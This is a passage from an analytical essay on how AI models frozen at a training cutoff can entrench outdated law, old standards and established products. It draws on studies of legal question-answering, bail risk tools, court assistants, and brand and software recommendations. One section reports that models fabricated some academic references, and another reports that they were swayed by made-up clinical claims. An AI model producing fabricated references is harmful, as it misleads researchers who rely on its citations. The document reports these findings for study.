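| Rented model, quick purchase | 9 months | 3 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
| Three-year replacement | 9 months | 12 months | 36 months | 39 months | 57 months |
| Twenty-year service | 9 months | 12 months | 240 months | 141 months | 261 months |

These ages are for the newest text in the training data, and most of the text is older. They apply only to information stored in the model's weights, not to documents the office supplies through retrieval.

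For an office on the three-year plan, cutting procurement from twelve months to six lowers the model's average age by six months, as much as cutting the service life from three years to two. On the twenty-year plan, faster buying would make little difference. AI that makes old software cheaper to replace could shorten such long service lives.

Slow procurement can also use up most of the time that a rented model is available. GPT-5 will have been available through OpenAI's API for 16 months when it shuts down in December 2026. An office that took twelve months to approve it would have only four months to use it before having to switch. The office could instead approve updates faster, with less testing of each one, or run an open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw. An open-weight model would suit a cautious office well, and the office could still be using the same one twenty years later.

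Retraining a model every night wouldn't remove the delay entirely. If a lender waits two years to see whether borrowers repay, tonight's version can learn the full outcome only for loans made at least two years ago. Its newest complete evidence would be two years old, the same age as the rented model's information on its last day.

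## Whether people and updates around a model supply the adaptation it lacks

A model's weights become more out of date the longer it is in use, but the office using it doesn't have to rely on the weights alone. Staff can give the model new statutes, rewrite its instructions and reject bad drafts, and applicants can appeal. People who fear lock-in and people who dismiss it often agree about how a frozen model works, but disagree about whether staff and applicants will keep doing this and whether it would be enough.

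Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2019), in *Pretrained AI Models*, describe a released model as "computationally" immutable, because changing it takes so much computing, but "interpretively" flexible, because people can put it to uses its developers never imagined. They compare it to the Model T, which Ford sold as a passenger car and American farmers used to power washing machines and butter churns. Their account covers skilled users who retrain part of a model for a new task, but not people who only receive its output. They also warn that biases in the original model can survive retraining or even grow.

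Instructions and retrieval now let far more people adapt a model than could retrain one in 2019. But a caseworker who rejects a draft, or an applicant who appeals against it, affects later drafts only if whoever controls the instructions and the retrieval library acts on the rejection or appeal.

### Giving the model the amended statute

In Germany, a tenant contesting an eviction on grounds of hardship once had to send a signed letter. Since 1 January 2025, an email has been enough. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) tested whether ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 could apply changes like this one, using 115 questions about amendments that took effect after both models' training cutoffs.

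Each model answered from its weights alone, then with web search, then with passages from a library that recorded when each version of a statute was in force. The library software took the date of the events from the question, discarded every version that didn't apply on that date, and gave the model the most relevant paragraphs from the rest. The table gives the share of answers that earned full marks on each measure.

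| Model and source of law | Outcome | Version of the law | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, weights alone | 40% | 14% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-5.1, web search | 47% | 17% | 3% |
| ChatGPT-5.1, dated library | 83% | 75% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, weights alone | 24% | 5% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, web search | 63% | 56% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, dated library | 87% | 70% | 51% |

The outcome column overstates how well the models without a library did, because many of the questions have only two possible answers and a guess is often right. ChatGPT-5.1 rarely applied the right version of the law when answering from its weights, but it never declined to answer, whereas Claude declined 22 times.

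Retrieval can therefore supply most amended rules, if someone has built a library that includes dates. When Prior and colleagues removed the date filter for some of the questions, accuracy dropped substantially. Web search was a poor substitute. It ran only when a model called it, and a model's weights contain no record of which rules have changed since training.

Even with the dated library, only about half of the answers had fully correct reasoning. This matters especially in court, because later judges follow a ruling's reasons as well as its result. The test also has weaknesses, because one language model wrote the questions and another marked the answers. However, legal experts rejected more than half of the questions the first model produced, and the second model's marks agreed closely with a legal expert's on a sample of 192.

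### Old law for old cases

An office can't simply delete the old law when a new act takes effect. Suppose someone with $5,000 in savings claims benefits for December 2026 and the office decides the claim in March 2027. If the new act applies only from January, the old savings limit of $3,000 still governs the claim.

Prior and colleagues tested this by asking newer models 113 questions that depended on an earlier version of a statute. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome in 35% of cases from its weights and about 80% with the dated library. ChatGPT-5.2 rose from 50% to 73%. DeepSeek v3.2 improved less, from 37% to at most 50%.

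*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) looked for the same problem in 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from the years around the introduction of China's Civil Code. Models chose the right law in over 70% of the cases governed by the new law, but in fewer than 25% of those governed by the old law. They showed considerable knowledge of the different versions and the rules for choosing between them, but often failed to apply it to actual cases. Hints about those rules improved the results substantially.

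*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), an Indian study, found errors in the opposite direction when it tested three AI products on 60 contract-law cases. The products got 80–100% right on basic topics such as offer and acceptance. On the ten cases about a 2018 amendment and related developments, ChatGPT got 70% right, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%, and their mistakes tended to repeat the reasoning courts used before the amendment. With only ten cases, each mistake lowers a product's score by ten percentage points. Still, the amendment was years old by the time of the test, so a training cutoff later than a new law doesn't guarantee that a model will apply it.

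The Chinese and Indian results suggest that frozen models don't always favour older law. A model may favour whichever version its training text discusses most, though the Indian researchers note that their method couldn't reveal the cause. More computing when a model is used doesn't seem to solve the problem. *LexKairos* (2026), another test of how models handle time in law, found that longer reasoning generally improved scores but didn't fix models' poor recall of which version of a statute was which.

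Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, checked 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that 51% cite law that has since changed. In one, a woman died without a spouse, children or living parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The court refused her claim in 2014 because the law at the time didn't list siblings as heirs. A 2015 amendment added them, so a model given today's text would wrongly award the sister the money.

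The researchers gave 13 open-weight models the right section of the law, in either the version that applied to the case or the current version. On a ten-point scale based on Thai bar examinations, using the wrong version lowered scores by 0.45 points where the rule itself had changed, and made no difference where only the wording had. Where the section was no longer in the statute book, so that the models had no text to apply, scores fell by 0.79 points. These losses look small, perhaps because each case contains two or three questions on average and an amendment may affect only one of them, though that one question decides the outcome for the sister.

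Somebody also has to produce the current text. Legislatures often publish an amendment as a list of edits, such as replacing a figure in section 4 and deleting a phrase in section 9. An office might ask a language model to apply the edits, but *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites research in which models produced exactly the right text for only 50% of single amendments and 21% of series of amendments. It also cites work by Ahmed and others showing that outdated documents can stop a model from giving a correct answer it would otherwise have given. An old manual left in the benefits office's library could have this effect.

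### When the standard changes and the text doesn't

The savings limit is a number, so a clerk can put it in a document. The change in what the benefits tribunal meant by "live with" is harder to write down, because the tribunal never stated it in a ruling. A model given all the rulings might infer the newer meaning, or it might treat the son on the oil rig and the daughter who nursed her father as exceptions and keep the old meaning for everyone else.

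The nearest evidence comes from research on overruled precedents. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) found that models did worse with older cases and relied on shortcuts, such as using the fact that an earlier case can't overrule a later one. They were less consistent when the task was open-ended. The study used precedents that courts had explicitly overruled, which should be easier to recognise than those that judges have gradually stopped following.

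The office's lawyers could read the rulings and add an instruction telling the assistant not to count the wages of a relative who moved in to provide care. The model would probably apply it well. But the lawyers would have turned a flexible standard into a fixed rule, which they would have to revise whenever the courts' rulings changed again. Judges used to make such adjustments while deciding cases, but now someone would have to make them as a separate job, and could do so only for the changes they noticed.

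Social attitudes are even harder to put in a document, and the survey experiments suggested that simply telling a model to follow current norms would achieve little.

To test whether a model follows an unannounced change, researchers could choose a legal doctrine that shifted over perhaps twenty rulings while the statute stayed the same. They would give those rulings to a model trained before the shift and compare its decisions on new facts with judges' decisions. The statutory tests can't show whether a model follows such a change, because their answers change when the text of the statute changes.

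### What Kentucky's judges did with a risk score

If documents can't convey a new standard to the model, the people who use the model might apply the standard themselves. They would have to be willing to depart from the model's output, and the best-known evidence that officials will do so comes from bail hearings.

A 2011 Kentucky law made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson studied the law's effects using data on more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people released rose only slightly, and both missed court dates and crime before trial increased. Over time, judges went back to their earlier bail habits.

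Kentucky and Virginia adopted risk tools partly to reduce the number of people in jail, but the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that many judges in both states ignored the recommendations that came with them. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges who resisted another risk tool, argues that many researchers assume, without evidence, that officials follow such tools uncritically.

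Kentucky is good evidence that a fixed formula does not automatically control the people who use it, but much weaker evidence that those people will adapt. The judges used their independence to move back towards what they had done before the reform. Caseworkers in a benefits office could do the same if they disliked the 2027 act, by overriding the assistant and continuing to refuse people with $5,000 in savings.

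Ben Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that people are bad at the task. They suffer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and when judges override an algorithm, they can make the decision worse. Green also thinks these policies help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms cause. Such policies remain popular. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes human review as the default safeguard in American proposals for AI in government.

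Automation bias and the resistance in Kentucky are compatible. A judge can ignore a risk score without extra work because she has to make the decision anyway, but a caseworker who rejects a finished draft has to write another one. I therefore expect people to defer more to language models that write drafts than they did to risk scores, though the bail studies can't confirm this.

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The agency could adopt the algorithm only after the public reviewed this case and approved it democratically. This would probably stop some bad systems. But the approval would come before adoption, when the model is newest, so an agency worried about lock-in would need to repeat the process every few years.

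### Los Angeles and its four-minute reviews

A default judgment is a ruling for the claimant made because the defendant didn't respond. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County receive up to 30,000 requests for such judgments in debt cases each year. Attorneys there spend about four minutes on each case, checking more than a dozen legal requirements in files that average 55 pages.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. The audit found that the court should have refused judgment in 4% of them because of serious defects, and should have reduced the award in another 10%. The researchers then worked with the court's judges and attorneys to build the Default Assistant, which uses language models to check each requirement and cites the passages it relies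 on. In a trial with 66 law students, those who had the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. However, the people who built the tool also evaluated it, and attorneys with four minutes may use it differently from law students with plenty of time.

The Default Assistant is designed to leave every decision with the attorneys and judges, so they can override any recommendation. But it checks a list of requirements that the researchers and the court drew up as of September 2025, and someone has to revise that list when the law or the court's reading of it changes. Appeals are unlikely to prompt a revision, because defendants respond in only 6% of the debt cases filed in that court, and people who never answered a claim will seldom appeal the result.

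Worledge and colleagues cite Crootof's argument and call technological lock-in an open problem, but their work also contains an example of the opposite effect. Several of the court's judges are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules, which would make each case slower to check by hand. An AI assistant that did part of the checking could make the stricter reading practical. The researchers also had law students relabel the cases, because the court's decisions might have reflected its shortage of time.

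### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

Pakistan has gone further, with judges using JudgeGPT in their daily work. This assistant for trial courts retrieves passages from the country's statutes and rulings. Researchers developed it with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains judges, and Pakistan's Supreme Court has described it as tailored to the country's legislation, procedure and case law.

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 judges in 118 courts to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT and training in using it, the second received JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology, and the third took only the general course. Training in the tool raised its use about fourfold compared with the general course. In a district with a typical share of judges from the first group, courts resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. As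 in Los Angeles, the evaluators helped build the tool.

Judges mainly asked JudgeGPT to explain legal concepts and help with drafting. Those with specific training used it more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, where its answers are harder to check. This should reduce the risk of lock-in, because a judge who settles the legal question herself can take new ideas about the law into account even if the model hasn't learned them.

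The rate of appeals fell slightly, which Mehmood and colleagues reasonably take as a sign that quality didn't suffer. But fewer appeals could also hinder the development of law, since higher courts revise legal rules by hearing appeals. If better-written judgments persuade more losing parties not to appeal, the higher courts will see fewer of the cases in which a rule has started to produce bad results. JudgeGPT's library also depends on those courts for new rulings.

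American federal judges have no common system like this. According to PYMNTS's *Study Finds 60% of Federal Judges Incorporate AI in Court Work* (2026), most of them have used at least one generative AI tool in their judicial work. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that daily use is rare, and that about 43% of judges are optimistic about AI while about 42% are concerned. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, judges can avoid the most advanced models, try them through personal accounts, or use whatever AI comes with their legal research service. If a judge uses a personal account, the court would normally have no record of which model version she consulted or how often she rejected its answers. The vendor of a research service decides when to update its AI.

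There is less evidence about caseworkers. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on delays in American food assistance, mentions a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. A chatbot that still used last year's savings limit after it had changed wouldn't be accurate.

### Reading an override rate

An agency that recorded every override could look for signs that its model was becoming outdated, but the override rate alone can be misleading. Suppose that 5% of the eligibility assistant's drafts are wrong in its first year, and that caseworkers override 60% of the wrong drafts and 2% of the correct ones. By the third year, changes in the law and in family life have made 15% of the drafts wrong. The table compares caseworkers who are as careful as before with caseworkers who have come to trust the assistant and now override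 only 20% of its wrong drafts.

| | Drafts that are wrong | Errors caught | Override rate | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 5% | 60% | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| Third year, careful staff | 15% | 60% | 10.7% | 7.7% |
| Third year, trusting staff | 15% | 20% | 4.7% | 13.7% |

In the office with trusting staff, the override rate barely changes while wrong decisions more than triple. A manager who saw only that rate might conclude that the model was still working well. To detect the increase in errors, the office would need a yearly blind check of a random sample of claims, like the one that would expose a wrong estimate of fraud.

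It also matters which decisions caseworkers override, because the overall rate could rise by the same amount for different reasons. Caseworkers who increasingly overturn refusals in families where someone provides care may have noticed a change that the model missed. But if their overrides bring back the results of the old law, the office has the same problem as Kentucky.

An override also corrects only one case. The assistant will produce the same draft for the next caseworker unless somebody reads the record of overrides and successful appeals and updates the instructions or the library. An agency that wants its staff to supply the adaptation would have to assign someone to do this and let applicants' representatives see the record.

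### Whether institutions still need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a broader reason to doubt that people will supply the adaptation a model lacks. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse or leave if it treats the public badly enough. If AI does more of the work, institutions have less reason to respond to people, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

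The argument applies to any AI that is good and cheap enough to replace people, and a frozen model can be both. If the benefits office used the eligibility assistant to replace most of its 200 caseworkers, it would lose the people who might have objected to a harsh new policy. An institution with a frozen model still needs people for some work, such as maintaining the library and noticing new laws. A model that could learn these things might remove those jobs too, so on this argument continual learning could make the problem worse. But the few people who maintain a frozen model would have much less influence than a whole workforce, unless they were very hard to replace.

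One reply is that people can have political influence without supplying labour. Pensioners vote, and governments listen closely to them. Many benefits claimants don't work either, and they can still take the office to a tribunal. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that votes and rulings take effect only because officials carry them out, and that AI might take those officials' jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI delegates that could argue for people's interests. An applicant's own assistant might find grounds for an appeal that she would have missed, and many good appeals would be hard for any office to ignore. But such help may arrive unevenly. In the Los Angeles court, Worledge and colleagues expect that debt buyers may use AI to file even more claims, and 94% of the people they sue there don't respond.

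## Whether fixed models favour established firms, products and technologies

People also ask models what to buy. Suppose the benefits office needs software to read scanned documents, and a manager asks a chatbot with a training cutoff of January 2027 to suggest five products. Supplier A has sold such software since 2012. Supplier B launched a better and cheaper product in March 2027.

The training data contain fifteen years of reviews, manuals and forum posts about A. A model asked for a good product tends to name those that appear often in such text, so A will probably be among the five. B's product didn't exist at the cutoff, so the chatbot can't suggest it without searching the web. The manager compares the five and buys A, and its new users write about it online. The next model's training data then contain even more about A, which is another feedback loop. If hundreds of agencies ask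 the same model, they will all overlook B.

Much of this would happen without freezing, because even a model retrained last night would have far more text about A than about B in its training data. Researchers call the tendency to recommend whatever is already popular "popularity bias", and online shops' recommendation systems have it too. Freezing also means that the model can't name B from its weights until someone retrains or replaces it, and that its information about A dates from January 2027, even if A's product has since become unreliable.

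An experiment in which a model favours famous brands over obscure ones is evidence of popularity bias, but it doesn't show whether the model's lack of learning after training has an effect. To find that effect, researchers have to compare names that appear in the model's training data with names that don't, test one model with and without web search, or compare successive versions of a model.

### Brands and products

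Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, made the first two of these comparisons. They put 80 shopping questions, based on what Italians type into search engines, to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar. They asked each question with web search on and off, and with different descriptions of the buyer, and collected 19,200 answers. The models mentioned brands in the most popular fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand.

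Web search made almost no difference to this bias. Monaco and colleagues measured popularity by the number of Google searches for a brand's name. A brand with ten times as many searches as another appeared in 0.87 more answers out of every 100 with web search off, and in 0.89 more with it on. One reason may be that large brands also have more current web pages about them. Another may be that models search for names they already know. In travel questions, 45% of the most popular brands that GPT-5.5 mentioned were already in its first search query, compared with 7% of the least popular. The sample included only brands that at least one model had mentioned five times, so it excluded newcomers that no model named.

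In their second experiment, Monaco and colleagues gave four models five product pages to rank, with web search off. They changed the brand and product names on one page and kept every other word the same. On average, the page ranked 0.44 places lower under invented names than under its real ones. The brand name accounted for 0.30 of the drop and the product name for the rest. A little-known real brand ranked 0.19 places above the invented one, but a famous real brand did no better than a little-known one.

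The models seem to have penalised names absent from their training data, but not names that were merely obscure. Freezing would produce that pattern, because every company founded after the cutoff is absent from the data. Retraining could probably remove much of this penalty once some text about a newcomer existed, while leaving popularity bias in place. But an invented brand differs somewhat from a real new one, which would soon have a website and some customers. Monaco and colleagues leave real brands founded after the cutoff to later research. A cautious human buyer might also prefer a company with a track record.

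In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) found that a known name gave a much larger advantage, but one that was easy to overcome. They showed three models lists of ten skincare products with identical prices, ratings, review counts and ingredients. One brand was real and nine were invented, and the models chose the real one in all 670 trials. But when an invented brand had a slightly better rating, a lower price or more reviews, it usually won. Chu and Hou estimate that 0.075 extra stars or a 7.3% lower price would let it win half the time. Claude switched less readily than the others. At the smallest rating advantage tested, it chose the invented brand in 22% of trials, compared with 92% for GPT and 83% for Gemini.

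Supplier B could cut its price by 7%, but it couldn't have more reviews than A in its first year. It could also lie about its product. When Chu and Hou added made-up clinical evidence to an unknown brand's description, the models chose that brand 73% of the time, although the products were otherwise identical. Either tactic works only if B's product is already among the options given to the model, and it isn't in the manager's conversation with the chatbot.

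Being well established doesn't guarantee a recommendation. In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked six models for up to five brands in each of five categories, with web search off, and repeated each request 40 times. The models never recommended L.L.Bean for hiking jackets, Craftsman for cordless drills or Philips for coffee makers. How readily people think of a brand, which marketers call salience, had little systematic relation to the brand's place in the lists.

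This seems to contradict Monaco and colleagues, but the two teams measured popularity differently. Malthouse and colleagues found that Google searches predicted the recommendations better than advertising, news coverage or Wikipedia page views. A company's age and size may therefore matter less than how many people search for it. The buyer's question also matters, since Craftsman appeared in 35% of the lists when the researchers described what particular buyers needed a drill for.

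### Programming languages and libraries

A coding assistant can install the product it chooses, so a developer may end up with a tool without comparing it with others. Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025), in *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, gave eight models programming tasks without saying which library (a package of ready-made code) to use. To build a web server, the models used Flask, released in 2010, in 88% of answers and FastAPI, released in 2018 and gaining users faster, in 9%. They used pandas, a data library from 2010, in 58% of a set of smaller tasks, and never used its newer rival Polars. For projects where speed made Python a poor choice, it was still the models' main language in 58% of cases.

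FastAPI and Polars both existed before these models' training ended, so their absence from the training data can't explain the result. It presumably contained much less code that used them. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) reports that models also wrote working code more often in mainstream languages and frameworks than in niche ones, so a developer who chose a niche language would get worse help with it. The paper calls this an "AI Productivity Tax", but adds that developers still weigh it against other things, such as the speed of the finished program.

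The models that Twist and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones favour old tools less. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave the same open-ended requests to three versions of Claude working in Anthropic's coding assistant. Some incumbents did extremely well, such as Stripe, which received 91% of the choices for handling payments. But when a web project needed a tool for working with its database, Prisma, released in 2019, dropped from 79% of answers with Sonnet 4.5 to 40% with Opus 4.5 and zero with Opus 4.6, and was replaced by Drizzle, released in 2022. Each of these percentages is based on at most 15 answers.

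Ong and Vikati suggest that newer training data caused the shift. *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a follow-up from their company, Amplifying, casts doubt on this because it lists the same training cutoff for all three versions. The follow-up repeated the requests with two newer models and counted how often each wrote its own code instead of using an existing product. A cache, in the last column, stores data temporarily so that a program doesn't have to fetch it twice.

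| Model | Training cutoff | Own code, all requests | Own code, caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | August 2025 | 11% | 0% |
| Opus 4.5 | August 2025 | 12% | 27% |
| Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 14% | 33% |
| Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 21% | 46% |
| Fable 5 | January 2026 | 21% | 57% |

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 also have the same cutoff, but Amplifying found that their usual answers to the same requests named the same tool only 80% of the time. A model's preferences evidently depend on how its developer trained it as well as on the date of its data. A frozen model keeps all of those preferences, so a company that stayed with Sonnet 4.5 would probably have kept getting Prisma after newer versions had dropped it, though only until November 2026, when Anthropic ends access to that model.

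When an AI assistant writes its own code instead of using an existing product, established and new products both lose a sale, but the established product's sale may only be delayed. In Amplifying's test, Fable 5 wrote 16 caches itself and each time named Redis, released in 2009, as the later replacement. Amplifying sells this kind of test to software companies, so it has a commercial reason to present the choices as important.

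Some of the inertia comes from instructions rather than training. Amplifying's *How AI Coding Agents Choose Your Stack* quotes a standing instruction for Claude Code to use a project's existing libraries and follow its existing patterns. The assistant would therefore tend to keep a project's old tools even if its training data favoured new ones, as a careful human programmer would. Anthropic could change this behaviour by editing a sentence, which it could not do with a preference in the weights.

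### References for researchers

Models that suggest academic papers tend to suggest famous ones. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined references from ten models in four fields. Some references were fabricated, but among those the researchers could confirm, the median paper had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model. The median paper in these fields has between 50 and 100. The models also favoured papers that are free to read, which made up 77–92% of the confirmed references but typically make up 50–55% of published research. Free papers may be easier for developers to include in training data, which would fit the idea that models recommend what appears most often in that data.

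Studies differ on whether models favour older papers. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025) cites a study by Petiska, who had ChatGPT write literature reviews in ten areas of environmental science and found that it preferred older, highly cited work. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) describes larger experiments by Algaba and others in which models preferred highly cited but more recent work. The teams set different tasks and may also have used different models or compared the references with different sets of papers.

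Popularity bias alone could explain most of these results. Freezing the model matters for papers published around the cutoff or later. A paper published a month before the cutoff had hardly any citations by then, however important it later became, and one published a month after is missing from the model. A researcher who relied on the model's weights would miss both and cite the famous papers again, adding to their lead. A search of a current database would find the new papers, though it might still rank the most cited ones first.

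### Half a million lines in eleven days

Customers often stay with an incumbent because switching is expensive, even when they know about alternatives. AI could weaken incumbents by making switching cheaper. The best-known example is Bun, a tool for building and running JavaScript programs.

Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes moving Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, and memory errors in it kept causing crashes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes his estimate that a small team would have needed a full year to rewrite it, and notes that a rewrite planned for nine months can take more than two years. Sumner instead used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. According to The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5*, about 64 copies of the model worked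 in parallel for 11 days and wrote more than a million lines. The new version fixed 128 bugs.

At normal prices the port would have cost about $165,000, or 31 cents per line of the original. Anthropic's coding assistant has run on the Rust version since 17 June 2026, and Willison (2026) writes that "barely anyone noticed" the change, apart from a faster start on Linux. The port therefore works well enough for a widely used product, and the evidence for this doesn't come only from Sumner.

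The comparison with a year of human work is his own estimate, because no team did the port by hand. He also had unusual advantages. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him, so he didn't have to pay for the model. He had worked on Bun since 2021, and its tests were in a different language from the program, so he could run them on both the old and new versions. His employer also benefits if the model looks impressive. One report from a developer in this position shows that a port of this size is possible, but it can't show how often such attempts succeed, because developers whose attempts failed have less reason to write about them.

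An old benefits system would be harder to convert reliably than Bun. At Bun's price per line, converting five million lines would cost about $1.5 million. But if nobody had written thorough tests, and the staff who understood the system's odder rules had retired, the office couldn't easily tell whether the new version paid people the right amounts, and checking could cost far more than the conversion. Cheap conversion would also have done little to displace the old mortgage score or the Social Security Administration's dictionary of occupations, which lasted because lenders' fees and the agency's regulations depended on them.

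Easier switching doesn't necessarily help newcomers. Sumner used AI to switch from Zig, the smaller and younger language, to a more established rival.

### When an advantage becomes lock-in

Monaco and colleagues, Chu and Hou, and Amplifying all measured what models recommended, not what people bought. A model could recommend supplier A every time without affecting A's market share if buyers ignored the advice or would have chosen A anyway. Evidence of lock-in would have to include data on sales, or on the number of new firms entering a market, after buyers started to rely on models.

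The effect on sales depends heavily on how many buyers look beyond the model's list. Suppose 1,000 agencies buy scanning software each year, and B would win 20% of those that considered it. If 30% of agencies consider only the products the model names, B sells to 140 agencies instead of 200, and if 90% do, B sells to 20.

B would also have to survive until its customers had a model that could name it. That could take about two years if they rented their models, and more than twenty if they kept the same one for that long. A's advantage would be temporary if B lasted that long and then caught up, but if B ran out of money first, A could keep its lead even after customers replaced the frozen model that had helped to protect it.

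Researchers could test this by tracking sales of new products as models that know about them replace models that don't. They could also compare how many firms enter markets where buyers rely heavily on chatbots with how many enter similar markets where they don't. To distinguish lock-in from satisfaction with the established product, they would need to show some buyers the newcomer's offer. If managers who had seen B's product still bought A's, the frozen model would not explain A's lead.

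An agency could get much the same information by advertising the contract openly and letting any supplier bid. B could then submit its own documents, and the model could use them even though its training data contained nothing about B. If the model treated bids as Chu and Hou's models treated skincare, a slightly lower price might be enough for B to win.
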